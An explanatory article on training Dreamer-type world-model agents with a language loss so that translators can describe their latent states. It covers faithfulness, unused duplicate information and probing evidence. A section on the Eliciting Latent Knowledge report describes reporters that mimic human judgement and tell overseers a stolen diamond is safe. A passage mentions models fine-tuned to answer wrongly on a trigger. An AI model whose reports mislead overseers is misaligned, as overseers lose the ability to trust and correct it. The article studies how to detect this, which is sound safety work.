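# Training world-model agents to predict language so that their latent states can be described

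## World models, latent states and the idea of a language loss

A world model is a neural network that predicts what an agent will observe next, and what reward it will receive, given the actions it takes. Some agents learn to act almost entirely from such a network's predictions. The network compresses the present situation into a long vector of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how that vector will change under different actions. The agent learns from these predictions which actions lead to reward. This works well in video games and on simulated robots, but people can't tell what the agent is about to do because the numbers in the latent state have no predefined meaning. One proposed remedy is to add a language task during training, so that the latent state contains the information a text decoder needs to describe the situation in words.

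*World Models* (Zidan, Pan et al., 2026), a survey of the field, begins its definition with an early control system by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a separate module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. David Ha and Schmidhuber later showed that an agent can train wholly inside simulations generated by its own model. The survey defines a world model as a probability distribution p(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ) over the next state, the next observation o and the reward r, given the current state s and action a. The state s could be the true state of the environment if the sensors showed everything, but they rarely do, so the model has to infer s from the history of observations and actions.

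Barker and Leonetti (2026), in *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*, worry about a household robot that carries a glass of red wine through a newly carpeted room to bring it to someone. Suppose the robot is in the kitchen and can reach the living room through a tiled hallway or across the newly carpeted dining room. Its camera shows only the worktop in front of it. The hallway door was open a minute ago, and the latent state has to retain that fact for the model's predictions about the hallway to be correct.

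### How a Dreamer-type agent works

Dreamer is a family of agents built on this idea. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version, DreamerV3, which learned over 150 tasks with one set of training settings. DreamerV3 has three networks: the world model, a critic that estimates how much reward will follow from a state, and an actor, the agent's policy, that chooses actions.

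At each time step t the world model does four things:

1. A sequence model updates the recurrent state, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), from the previous latent state and the last action. This is where the open hallway door can persist after it has left the camera's view.
2. An encoder takes the new camera image xₜ together with hₜ and produces a probability distribution, from which the model draws the sampled state zₜ.
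3. A dynamics predictor estimates zₜ from hₜ alone, without the image.
4. Decoders read hₜ and zₜ and output a reconstruction of the image, a predicted reward, and a prediction of whether the episode continues.

The pair (hₜ, zₜ) is the latent state. Its contents depend on the loss, the quantity that training reduces by using its gradient to adjust the network's weights. Dreamer's world-model loss is a weighted sum of three terms: the prediction loss (weight 1), the dynamics loss (1) and the representation loss (0.1). The prediction loss penalises errors in the reconstructed image, the reward and the continuation flag. The other two both measure the gap between the encoder's distribution for zₜ and the dynamics predictor's, but they differ in where Hafner and colleagues place a stop-gradient. A stop-gradient makes a loss term treat a quantity as a constant, so that term does not change the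 network that produced the quantity. The dynamics loss holds the encoder's distribution constant and changes only the predictor. The representation loss holds the predictor's distribution constant and moves the encoder slightly towards states that are easier to predict. Neither of these two terms affects training while the gap is below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), because training could otherwise settle on states that are trivial to predict and contain nothing about the image.

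Once the dynamics predictor works, the model can run without camera images. Starting from a state computed from stored experience, the actor picks an action, the sequence model computes the next h, and the dynamics predictor supplies the z that the encoder would otherwise draw from an image. Repeating these steps produces an imagined rollout. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same work, lists a horizon of 15 steps. In such a rollout, the robot can cross the dining room and hand over the glass without any real robot moving, and the reward predictor assigns a reward to the delivery.

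The actor and critic learn from these rollouts. The critic estimates the total reward that follows each imagined state, including reward beyond the last step, discounted by a factor of 0.997 per step. Training makes the actor more likely to choose actions that turned out better than the critic's estimate, with a small bonus for varying its actions. Meanwhile, the agent keeps acting in the environment, and the world model trains on the new experience.

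*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, classes Dreamer as background planning, meaning that its rollouts train the policy in advance. Dreamer's predecessor PlaNet instead searched through possible futures each time it chose an action. A trained Dreamer agent samples an action from its actor, with no lookahead. To describe the agent's "plan", one can have the world model generate a rollout under the current policy and then translate that rollout into words. The agent does not consult the rollout before it acts, so the translation is a forecast of the agent's behaviour and its effects rather than a plan it follows.

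The actor reads both h and z, but its gradient does not change the world model. It influences the latent state only indirectly, through the experience its actions collect. In *Dream to Control* (2019), which introduced the first Dreamer, the actor's gradient passes through the learned dynamics, but the world model stays fixed while behaviour is being learned. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), on the second version, states that actor and value gradients do not affect the representations. For the third version, Hafner and colleagues give the world model, critic and actor separate losses and separate parameters, and vitalab's summary of the preprint (2023) confirms that the actor-critic gradients do not reach the world model. This separation may not fully hold for the critic. In one experiment, Hafner and colleagues block "reward and value prediction gradients" from shaping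 the representations, which implies that some learning signal from value prediction reaches them in the normal DreamerV3.

The actor takes the latent state as input and does not change it. If a language loss adds a new fact to that state, the architecture does not force the actor to use it.

(One practical caution: PyTorch, whose TorchRL library includes a DreamerV3 implementation, warns that the original developers' code keeps changing and that its presets can differ from the paper. Agents built "on DreamerV3" need not share every number above.)

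### Why people cannot read the latent state

The recurrent state h is hard to interpret partly because it is large. In the 2023 preprint it has 1,024 units in the smallest model, 8,192 in the default and 12,288 in the largest. The bigger difficulty is that no term in the loss ties any unit to a meaning. The model can learn any code that the decoders can use, so two training runs may well encode the same kitchen differently. Barker and Leonetti call such representations "unintelligible".

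That claim is slightly too strong for Dreamer, which has an image decoder. Given five frames of video and the actions that follow, DreamerV3 can generate the next 45 frames, and an overseer who watched the robot imagine crossing the dining room would learn a good deal. But a picture covers only what the camera would capture. It does not show the hallway door behind the robot or indicate which object in view matters. Some world models produce no pictures at all. *MuDreamer* (2024), for example, presents a variant of DreamerV3 that learns without reconstructing images. A list of intended actions is not enough either. Barker and Leonetti point out that a robot that announces it will wipe the table has not said whether it expects objects on the table, or what it would do with them.

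### What a language loss adds

An auxiliary loss is a training objective added to a network's main one to shape its representations. A language loss usually involves a translator, a decoder that turns latent states into text, and a narrator, which supplies the reference descriptions used to train the translator. The narrator is often a small program that reads the simulator's true state and uses it to fill in sentences. The translation loss penalises the translator for giving low probability to the reference words. The full objective is L = L_world + β · L_trans, where β sets the weight of the translation loss.

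*What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) gives some of the cleanest evidence that an added head of this kind changes what a state contains, though with numerical targets and no language. Vakalis trained a DreamerV3-style model on images in which four slowly changing quantities competed with a visually dominant distractor. With a single value as the extra prediction target, a simple probe on the sampled state recovered little of the four quantities (R² = 0.10, where 1 would be perfect). With all four as targets, it reached 0.765. The number of quantities held in the state rose as the number of independent predictions increased from one to four. In a second environment, a model trained only to predict the next token failed to store a statistic present in its input, because storing it would have improved the loss by only about 0.3%. The model did store the statistic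 when a head was added to predict it. Vakalis calls this second analysis exploratory, and both environments are artificial.

If language behaves like her targets, which is a guess, a language loss should matter most for facts that the other losses barely reward. The world model will store the colour of the carpet anyway, because it needs the colour to reconstruct the image. But whether the hallway door is open affects few pixels for most of the day. If a narrator mentions the door in every description, the language loss consistently rewards the world model for keeping track of it.

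As Vakalis also states, a loss cannot put information into the latent state unless some training signal identifies it. Suppose the narrator's program reports the contents of a cupboard that the robot has never opened. The state cannot contain them, but the loss will still penalize the translator for leaving them out, so the translator will learn to guess.

Researchers have arranged language and world model in three main ways. The arrangements support different conclusions.

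**Language can be an input that the model also predicts.** In Dynalang, the agent that Lin, Du and colleagues (2024) built in *Learning to Model the World With Language*, the encoder reads words along with images, and the world model learns to predict both. The text comes from the agent's surroundings. If someone tells a robot "I put the bowls away", the sentence helps it predict what it will find in the cupboard. Text that such a model generates is primarily a prediction of what the robot will hear or read next, which may or may not be a description of its state.

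The agent receives no text. A translator learns to reproduce the narrator's descriptions from latent states, and the gradient from its errors also trains the world model that produces those states, as in the default version of Barker and Leonetti's Somniloquy.

The same translator can be placed behind a **stop-gradient**, so that its loss does not affect the world model's training. Barker and Leonetti also ran this version for comparison.

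With a stop-gradient, the translator can use only information that the state would have held anyway. If the gradient instead reaches the world model, training can add information to the state that makes the descriptions better. This is the aim, but there is a risk that only the translator uses the added information and that it has no effect on the actor.

### Describable, accurate, faithful, used

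It is easy to run together several ways in which a description can be good. Four terms keep them apart.

- A latent state is *describable* if a trained translator can produce the reference description from it.
- A description is *accurate* if it matches the world.
- A description is *faithful* if it matches what the latent state represents, including the model's mistakes.
- Described content is *used by the policy* if altering it in the latent state would change the agent's actions.

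The robot can have any of these without the next. Suppose the narrator's program prints "the hallway is clear" whenever the hallway door is open, and today a toy box lies behind the open door. The translator reproduces the sentence perfectly from the latent state, so the state is describable, but the description is false because of the toy box. A more careful narrator would fix this for the present but not for imagined rollouts, where the description concerns a future that may never happen. As Vakalis notes, a state can contain a variable that the model still advances incorrectly.

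A description can be accurate without being faithful to the latent state. In the cupboard example, the wine glasses were in the left-hand cupboard in nearly every training home, so the translator outputs "the glasses are in the left-hand cupboard" whenever the latent state indicates a kitchen. The sentence happens to be correct in this home, but the latent state contains nothing about the glasses. An overseer who took the sentence as a report of the robot's world model would be mistaken, because it reflects only a pattern the translator learned in training.

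A faithful description can also concern something that doesn't affect the policy. For example, the state may represent the new carpet and the translator may report it, but the robot still carries the wine across the dining room. Editing the vector to represent bare floorboards wouldn't change the robot's route. The description tells the overseer something true about the world model, but it doesn't help predict what the robot will do.

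These properties are also not ordered so that each one implies those before it. Suppose someone has shut the hallway door since the robot last looked. A faithful description would be "the hallway door is open", which is false but useful, because it would warn the overseer that the robot is about to head for a closed door. Standard training penalises this description because the narrator generates the reference, "the door is closed", from the true state. If people in this house usually shut the door within a minute, the translator can learn to write "closed" while the world model's own rollouts still pass through the doorway. If the translator's gradient reaches the world model, training may correct the model too, but with a stop-gradient it corrects only the text. Content in the latent state can also influence the policy without ever appearing in a description. For example, a robot may stop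 for the dog every time even though the narrator's program has no sentence about dogs.

These properties require different tests. Comparing the translator's output with the narrator's shows whether states are describable, and comparing it with the simulator's true state shows whether the descriptions are accurate. Neither comparison shows whether the policy uses the content of the latent state. To test that, an experimenter has to change the content and see whether the actions change too. Faithfulness is probably the hardest to establish, because it requires a second way of finding out what the state represents. In Dreamer, the image decoder can sometimes provide one. If the text describes the door as closed but the decoded rollout shows it open, the translator is not describing the model's state faithfully.

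Published results mostly begin with the two easy comparisons, and a fluent, correct sentence can pass both while leaving harder questions open. For any agent trained to predict language, we still need to know whether the description matches what the world model represents, and whether the agent would have acted differently if that content had been different.

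## Why a latent state can be describable and still be ignored by the policy

Writing out the joint objective shows why good descriptions don't guarantee that the policy uses what they describe. Let θ stand for the world model's weights, φ for the translator's weights, s for the latent state (h, z) and y for the narrator's description. Training minimises

L(θ, φ) = L_world(θ) + β · L_trans(θ, φ), with L_trans = E[−log q(y | s)].

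Here q(y | s) is the probability the translator gives the narrator's exact words, and E is the average over the training data. The actor has its own weights and loss, and neither appears in the formula.

### What the translation loss can reward

A standard identity from information theory splits the translation loss into two parts:

L_trans = H(Y | S) + E[KL(p(y | s) ‖ q(y | s))].

H(Y | S), the conditional entropy, is the uncertainty about the narrator's words that remains once the latent state is known. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the gap between two probability distributions and is zero only when they are equal. The distribution p(y | s) is how often the narrator prints y when the agent is in state s. Improving the translator can close the gap between p and q, but it can't change H(Y | S), which is therefore the lowest loss any translator can reach from a given set of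 states.

To lower the loss further, training has to change the states. With an ideal translator, the loss equals the conditional entropy H(Y | S) = H(Y) − I(Y; S), where H(Y) measures how varied the narrator's descriptions are and I(Y; S) is the information that the state shares with them. The world model can't change what the narrator prints about a stored situation, so the gradient can reduce the loss only by raising I(Y; S), which pushes the state to keep what the narrator mentions.

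Suppose the narrator reports only whether the hallway door is open, and the door is open half the time. A state with no information about the door leaves a loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. A state that records the door correctly 90% of the time leaves 0.325 nats, and one that always records it correctly leaves nothing. (A real translator has limited capacity, so the gradient also pushes the state towards a form that this particular translator can decode easily.)

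Two agents carrying wine through a house can have the same world model, translator and training data but choose their routes differently. One takes the tiled hallway whenever its state records an open door, while the other always crosses the new carpet. The language-prediction loss L is identical for both, so minimising it can't favour the agent whose route depends on the door. The reward might favour that agent, but it acts through the actor's own loss and would do so without a translator.

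### One bit stored twice

A policy can also depend on a described fact without depending on the part of the state that produces the description. Suppose two units of the state, A and B, each equal 1 when the door is open and 0 when it is closed. The translator reads only A and the actor reads only B.

| A | B | Text | Route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | "the door is open" | hallway |
| 0 | 0 | "the door is closed" | dining room |
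| 0 (edited) | 1 | "the door is closed" | hallway |
| 1 | 0 (edited) | "the door is open" | dining room |

In normal operation, only the first two rows occur. H(Y | S) is zero, translation is perfect, and the text also predicts the robot's route every time, so an overseer could compare the two over thousands of runs without finding an exception. But flipping A changes only the text, not the route.

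The policy uses information about the door, since changing both units changes the route, but it ignores A, the copy the translator reads. This is harmless until the copies disagree, which can happen if an imagined rollout updates A but not B, or if an overseer edits A to try to send the robot another way.

Such a clean split is an extreme case, and it requires the two copies to differ in some way. If A and B were equally large and equally easy to read, a linear translator trained from zero weights would weight them equally, and so would a linear actor. A language loss could plausibly create the difference. Image and reward prediction may already have stored the door as a tangled combination of many units, which the actor has learned to use. Training can then lower the translation loss by untangling that combination or by writing a second, cleaner record elsewhere, and both reduce L equally.

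The latent state may hold two copies of a fact, one used to predict language and another used by the actor. This problem is greatest for facts that the world model would have stored without the language loss. For example, if the state contains information about a door only because of the language loss, there may be just one copy, and an actor that uses the information must then read that copy, though it can still ignore the information altogether.

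### Does a bottleneck make copies too expensive?

One reply is that a world model has no room to store the same fact twice. Dreamer-type agents penalise a sampled state z that the model could not predict from h, so a second copy of a surprising fact should increase the penalty. Lin and colleagues publish the full loss for Dynalang, which builds on DreamerV3, so the increase is easy to work out. The arithmetic below is an illustration and does not come from their paper.

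The penalty on the encoder is 0.1 · max(1, KL), where KL measures the gap between the encoder's distribution for z and the distribution predicted for z. The state z is a list of categorical variables, each taking one of a fixed set of values. This example assumes that the predictor gives each variable a separate distribution, so it can't represent two variables always agreeing. The robot sees the door for the first time, and h doesn't indicate whether it will be open. After seeing it, the encoder gives the correct value a probability of 1, while the predictor gave it 1/2. Recording the door's state in one variable adds ln 2 = 0.693 nats to the KL, and recording it in two adds ln 4 = 1.386 nats, because the predictor gave the correct pair a probability of 1/4.

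| What z carries about the door | KL from the door (nats) | Encoder penalty if the rest of z is fully predictable | Encoder penalty if the rest of z already costs 3 nats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | 0 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| one copy | 0.693 | 0.100 | 0.369 |
| two copies | 1.386 | 0.139 | 0.439 |

The first nat carries no penalty, so in an otherwise predictable scene one copy adds nothing to the loss and the second adds 0.039. In a busy scene, where other surprises already use up that nat, each copy adds 0.069. Dynalang's other KL term, with weight 0.5, trains the predictor and doesn't push the encoder to drop a copy at that step.

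These penalties are small compared with the translation loss. With β = 1, the weight that Lin and colleagues give their own language loss, a translator that recovers the door from the existing tangled record with 98% reliability still has a loss of 0.098 nats at each step whose description mentions the door. A clean second copy would remove that loss and add a penalty of at most 0.069 nats, so it would reduce the total loss after one such step. At 99% reliability, the remaining loss is 0.056 nats per step, and the reduction would take two such steps.

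It may well get those steps, because the door is surprising only once. At the next step h can contain the fact, so the predictor can infer it, and any further copy in z that is predictable from h adds nothing to the KL. No loss term limits the number of copies in h, which has thousands of units. A single copy in z can therefore become two in h without added penalty, and the actor and the translator both read h.

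z also has enough capacity to store duplicate information. *DreamFormer* (2026), which presents a robot agent with a transformer world model, describes the fixed KL weights of DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 as tuned for a 32 × 32 latent space. Thirty-two variables with 32 possible values each can hold up to 160 bits, and a duplicate of the door's state takes one bit.

So the bottleneck reply fails for Dynalang's numbers. The calculation shows that copies would use little of the state's capacity and add little to the penalty, but not that training produces them. A much smaller state, or a heavier penalty that also covered h, would change this conclusion.

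### The target is the narrator's text

Training on the translation loss also moves the translator away from faithful reports when the state is wrong, as when someone has shut the hallway door since the robot last looked. Suppose the door is now shut in 70% of the situations in which the state still represents it as open. A translator that reports what the state represents, giving "open" a probability of 99%, has an average loss of 3.23 nats. A translator that gives "closed" a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.61 nats, the minimum for these states.

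A state that recorded every open door as closed and every closed door as open would have exactly the same H(Y | S) as one that recorded every door correctly, because a translator can swap the words. The translation loss measures only how well the state predicts the narrator's text. It doesn't depend on whether the rest of the world model treats that state as an open door or a closed one, although the losses for images and rewards will often correct such errors.

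### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report on AI safety, studies a harder version of this problem using an imagined AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor network takes camera footage and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Some plans might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a fake. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow, but a person watching the footage sees what looks like the real diamond, still in place. The designers therefore attach a second output head, called the reporter, and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room, using simple cases in which people can tell what happened.

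At least two different reporters would do well on those cases. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal variables into human concepts and answers from them. The *human simulator* uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. Their answers agree wherever people judge correctly, so their training losses are equal. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes. When a plan involves tampering that no person would notice, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

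A translator trained on a program's descriptions is in a somewhat better position, because the narrator reads the simulator's true state and a misleading camera can't affect its descriptions. Christiano and colleagues agree that true labels for cases that people misjudge would favour the direct translator. But real homes have no such labels, so people would have to write the descriptions. Even in simulation, a translator that learns the narrator's rules, including the one that missed the toy box, will score better than one that reports the box from the state.

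Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample to each of the eight remedies they consider. The first three in the table enlarge the training data, and the others add a penalty during training.

| Remedy | How it can fail |
| --- | --- |
| A person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and labels the outcome | The reporter simulates a better-informed person who checks for every trick that people could devise. It still misses tampering that nobody understands. |
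| AI assistants help people understand more | Gradient descent may acquire some knowledge more cheaply than assisted science can, so the predictor stays ahead on the same computing budget. |
| People adopt whichever model of the world predicts best | That model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", and people then can't label anything except the footage. |
| Penalise complex reporters | Direct translation becomes more complex as the predictor grows, while simulating a person does not. |
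| Penalise computation time | Simulating a person may be quick if the training questions need no difficult inference. |
| Penalise reading variables that the predictor computes late | The predictor may settle what a person will believe before it settles what is true. |
| Penalise reporters that work with many different predictors | A reporter can check for its own predictor and answer nonsense for all others. |
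| Penalise inconsistent answers across inputs | A reporter can learn to pass whatever consistency checks people apply. |

The penalty on late variables is the closest to what world-model translators already do. The predictor computes the predicted footage last, and the human simulator needs that footage, whereas the direct translator can stop as soon as the diamond's fate is settled. A Dreamer translator similarly reads the latent state, which is computed before the decoded image. The penalty can fail when a thief first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect it. Once the camera is compromised, the predictor can already establish that people will believe the diamond is safe, though the theft is still undecided. A reporter penalized for using late variables can answer "safe" at that point.

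The penalties on complexity and computation transfer less well. They depend on a person taking a lot of capacity and computation to simulate, and a narrator that fills in sentence templates needs little of either. For example, "In a kitchen, the glasses are in the left-hand cupboard" takes very little capacity to learn.

A later proposal rewards reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator ignores most of that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also gives a counterexample to this proposal. The reporter can use the state as a random seed to choose among the situations that fit the footage, so its answers change with the state without describing what it represents. Likewise, showing that a translator's text changes with the latent state is not enough to show that the text is faithful.

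Christiano and colleagues reject a remedy as soon as they can describe one plausible counterexample, because they want a method that works for arbitrarily capable systems. They don't claim that ordinary training will usually find the human simulator. In their report, Christiano estimates perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists, and they consider the computation penalty more promising than the earlier remedies.

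*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* tested models fine-tuned to answer systematically wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple linear probes, especially on the middle layers, usually still recovered the right answer. A probe can evidently distinguish what a network represents from what it outputs, at least when the errors were added deliberately through fine-tuning.

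### Decodable but unused information in trained networks

The two-copies agent is hypothetical, but researchers have found similar patterns in real networks, mostly ones that process language. They usually use a probe, a small model trained to recover some property from a network's internal activations. A translator behind a stop-gradient is a probe that outputs sentences.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In a control version of the task, every sentence had its main verb in the past tense, so tense could not help with any judgement. Probes still recovered tense from these networks' representations with roughly 78% to 83% accuracy, about as well as from networks trained with mixed tenses. Guessing gives 50%. Much of this accuracy came from pretrained word vectors. With random initial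 vectors, it fell to between 61% and 63%, still above chance.

Ravichander and colleagues used an artificial task to remove the influence of word vectors. The network had to compare the first letters of two strings, while the letter c appeared at random in half of them. A probe could detect the c well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. When they shrank the network's hidden layer, task accuracy held steady and the probe's accuracy fell. This partly supports the bottleneck reply, since a tight representation drops information that doesn't help reduce any loss. But a language loss rewards keeping the facts in the description, so those would probably be among the last to be dropped.

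These experiments show that networks store information they don't need. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests what a network uses by removing information from BERT, a language model that predicts words. The method trains a linear probe for a property, deletes the directions the probe relies on, and repeats this with a new probe on what remains until no probe beats guessing the most common class. The paper then compares how well BERT predicts words after this removal with how well it does after the same number of random directions are deleted.

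| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before removal | After removal | After random removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could easily find phrase boundaries in BERT's representations, yet BERT predicted words slightly better when Elazar and colleagues removed that information. Across the six properties they tested, a very small sample, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance for the task. But when they hid the word BERT had to predict, as in its original training, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%. A property that no longer matters at the last layer may also have mattered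 in an earlier one.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly confirmed this and made it more specific. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image networks that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the parts of the representation that belong to the objects, but transplanting those parts from another image no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, transplants flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count, so a failed translation does not prove that the policy lacks a fact.

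*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks activations into many features and ranks them separately by their weight in a probe and by their effect on the model's output. Many features that mattered to the probe had little effect on the output, but a shared subset consistently influenced both. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), probes were informative in both Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, two models that handle images and text, but editing along a single direction had a clear selective effect in Chameleon-7B and none in BAGEL. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a sufficiently flexible probe can exploit noise even when the property is absent, which is a reason for caution about large translators.

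*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) provides the closest real counterpart to copies A and B. They studied a small transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states, for which they could compute both the ideal internal estimate of the hidden state and the correct output for any such estimate. An ordinary least-squares probe decoded the estimate about 42 times more accurately than a ridge probe, which penalizes large weights. But when they used each probe's directions to edit the estimate, the network's output error was about 110 times larger with the ordinary probe. The ordinary probe's directions were almost perpendicular to those that an intervention-based search had found to steer the network.

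The reason is visible in the formula for the probe's weight on a direction v (one of the principal components of the activations):

w = cov(v, f) / (var(v) + λ/n),

where f is the property, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0, a direction in which the activations barely vary gets a huge weight if it has even a slight covariance with the property. The network may make no use of that direction. A positive λ stops the denominator from approaching zero.

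Emneby and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-2-7B, a large language model, with people's birth years. For example, they took the activation for someone born in the 1920s and replaced its component along the probe's direction with the value for someone born in the 1980s. With the ordinary probe, the model's predicted decade was as far from the target as with no edit (a squared error of 13.7). The ridge probe reduced the error to 7.1. They fitted and scored these probes on the same 8,000 prompts, so some of the ordinary probe's apparent accuracy may come from overfitting. The small transformer doesn't have that problem because its data covered every possible sequence up to eight symbols.

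None of these networks was trained with a translator whose gradient shaped the representation. Such a gradient could make the latent state encode the described facts more strongly, so that an actor could pick them up more easily, and the actor keeps learning as the state changes. A joint language loss might therefore give better results, but only interventions can confirm that it does.

The two-copies agent also shows why one intervention may not be enough. Flipping A tests whether the actor depends on the translator's copy. Elazar and colleagues' repeated removal would erase B as well as A, so it would test whether the actor depends on the door at all. Both tests need random edits of the same size as a control, since any damage to the latent state may change the route. Even with this control, an edited state may be one the world model would never produce, and the actor might respond to it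 differently than to a real closed door.

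## What can be read from agents that were never trained on language

A language loss is worth adding only if it lets a translator read something from the agent's latent states that it could not read from behind a stop-gradient. Barker and Leonetti's stop-gradient version of Somniloquy is one test of this. An earlier test used a wider range of questions and several kinds of predictive training.

### An exploring agent and nine kinds of question

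Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*, put agents in an L-shaped 3D room containing 2 to 20 objects. The objects came in 50 types, which the paper calls shapes (such as chairs, teddies and buses), and 10 colours. At each step the agent received a small first-person image. It earned a reward of 1 the first time it visited each object, whatever the object's shape or colour. Once it had visited them all, the rewards became available again. Each episode lasted 900 steps.

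Every agent had the same core, an LSTM, which is a recurrent network that carries a memory vector from one step to the next. The policy chose actions from that vector. Unlike Dreamer-type agents, these agents did not learn from imagined rollouts, and the policy's gradient helped shape their state. The plain LSTM agent trained on reward alone. The other two added a second network that started from the agent's state, received the actions the agent went on to take, and ran up to 16 steps ahead. In the CPC|A agent, this network had to distinguish the encoding of the real future image from encodings of unrelated images. In the SimCore agent, it had to predict the pixels of the future image.

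The translator was another LSTM. It started from the agent's state, received the question at each of 12 steps and gave a one-word answer. A stop-gradient kept the translator's training from changing the agent. Das and colleagues scored the answer at the end of the episode, when the object the question was about could be far out of view, so the answer had to come from memory.

Two other agents provide low and high reference scores. One received blank images, so its score shows how often the decoder can guess correctly from the wording of the questions alone. The other had no stop-gradient, so errors on the questions trained the whole agent. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with CPC|A shortened to CPC.

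| Example question | Blank images | Plain LSTM | CPC | SimCore | Trained on the questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What shape is the red object? | 4 | 4 | 6 | 72 | 96 |
| What is the colour of the chair? | 10 | 10 | 8 | 81 | 81 |
| Is there a cushion? | 63 | 54 | 64 | 72 | 60 |
| How many chairs are there? | 24 | 34 | 39 | 39 | 45 |
| How many blue objects are there? | 24 | 38 | 39 | 57 | 57 |
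| Are there as many of one kind as of another? (two question types) | 49, 70 | 53, 70 | 50, 70 | 56, 73 | 51, 76 |
| What is the blue object near the table? | 4 | 4 | 6 | 30 | 41 |
| What is the colour of the chair near the table? | 9 | 9 | 10 | 59 | 72 |
| All types | 29 | 31 | 32 | 60 | 63 |

The plain LSTM agent learned to visit every object in the room more than once, but the decoder could not identify any of them from the agent's state. A larger decoder did no better. Object counts decoded from the state were more accurate than guessing, perhaps because the agent receives its last reward as an input and so can keep some track of how many objects there are.

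CPC|A is the more surprising failure, because it collected more reward than the plain agent and a separate decoder could draw a better top-down map of the room from its state. But it stayed at chance on shape and colour, and Das and colleagues could not fix this by changing how they chose the unrelated images. A network can probably reject an unrelated image from the viewpoint alone, without recording whether the object is a chair. Pixel prediction penalises that omission more, since drawing a chair as a bus increases the error. The same ranking appeared in a second simulator, DeepMind Lab, where Das and colleagues asked only about colour and changed none of the training settings.

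Das and colleagues also checked whether the decoder had merely memorised pairs. They withheld some combinations from its training, which might include questions about blue cars and green tables but none whose answer was a blue table. SimCore's accuracy on the withheld combinations was somewhat lower than on the training ones but still well above chance. A narrator therefore may not need a sentence for every combination of attributes. They treat this as only circumstantial evidence that the agent's state stores colour and shape separately, because the separation could also happen in the decoder.

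### What the gap to the question-trained agent shows

The agent trained on the questions scores 96% on shape, 24 points above SimCore. This shows that the images contain the answer and that a recurrent agent can remember it until the end of the episode, so SimCore's shortfall comes from its training rather than from the room.

The missing answers may still have been in SimCore's state. In the earlier decomposition of the translation loss, a wrong answer can come from H(Y | S), information the state lacks, or from the KL term, information this decoder fails to extract. Das and colleagues found that SimCore's accuracy rose as they increased the decoder's depth from 1 to 12 steps and fell beyond that, so at least some answers were present in a form that a shallow decoder missed. Training on the questions can make the agent store more information and also store it in a form that is easier to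 decode, and the 24-point gap doesn't show how much each effect contributed. Das and colleagues also don't state whether the question-trained agent kept SimCore's pixel prediction, so the two agents may differ in more than the stop-gradient.

The gap between the question-trained agent and SimCore is largest on the shape question. Across all nine question types, the difference is 3 points. The two agents do equally well on colour, but the question-trained agent does worse than SimCore on whether an object exists, and no better than the agent with blank images. Das and colleagues suggest that the losses for different questions and for exploration may compete.

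The yes-or-no questions provide little evidence either way, because guessing already does well on them. On the six other types, SimCore achieved between 70% (which object is near another) and 100% (colour, and counts by colour) of the question-trained agent's improvement over the blank-image score, without any language gradient. That is a high baseline for a language loss to beat, at least for facts about visible objects in a single room.

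The experiment does not show that the policy used these facts. Remembering what an object looks like might help the agent avoid a second visit, but Das and colleagues did not edit any states to test this.

### A large translator on a frozen Dreamer model

In *From Foresight to Forethought*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) used DreamerV3's latent states to generate full sentences describing what a robot is about to do, rather than one-word answers. They trained the world model on about 300 recordings per task of a robot arm picking things up, and then froze it. Given the current camera images and a plan of 64 actions, the world model predicted 64 latent states. Every fourth state passed through a single linear layer into Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, an openly available model that handles images and text. They fine-tuned Llama on narrations they wrote by hand, so that it would describe details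 such as whether the gripper takes a cup by the handle or by the rim.

| What the narrating model received | Correct narrations, cup and bag tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Latent states from the imagined rollout | 82% |
| Latent states encoded from the real future images | 85% |
| The current image and the plan written out as numbers, no world model | 37% |
| Images decoded from the imagined rollout (GPT-4o, no fine-tuning) | 35% |
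| The real future images (GPT-4o, no fine-tuning) | 52% |

A world model trained only to predict images and its own next state can therefore support quite detailed narration. The last two rows don't show that latent states contain more than the decoded pictures, because GPT-4o was not trained on this task and failed on nearly half the real recordings too. A fair comparison would use a model fine-tuned on the decoded images.

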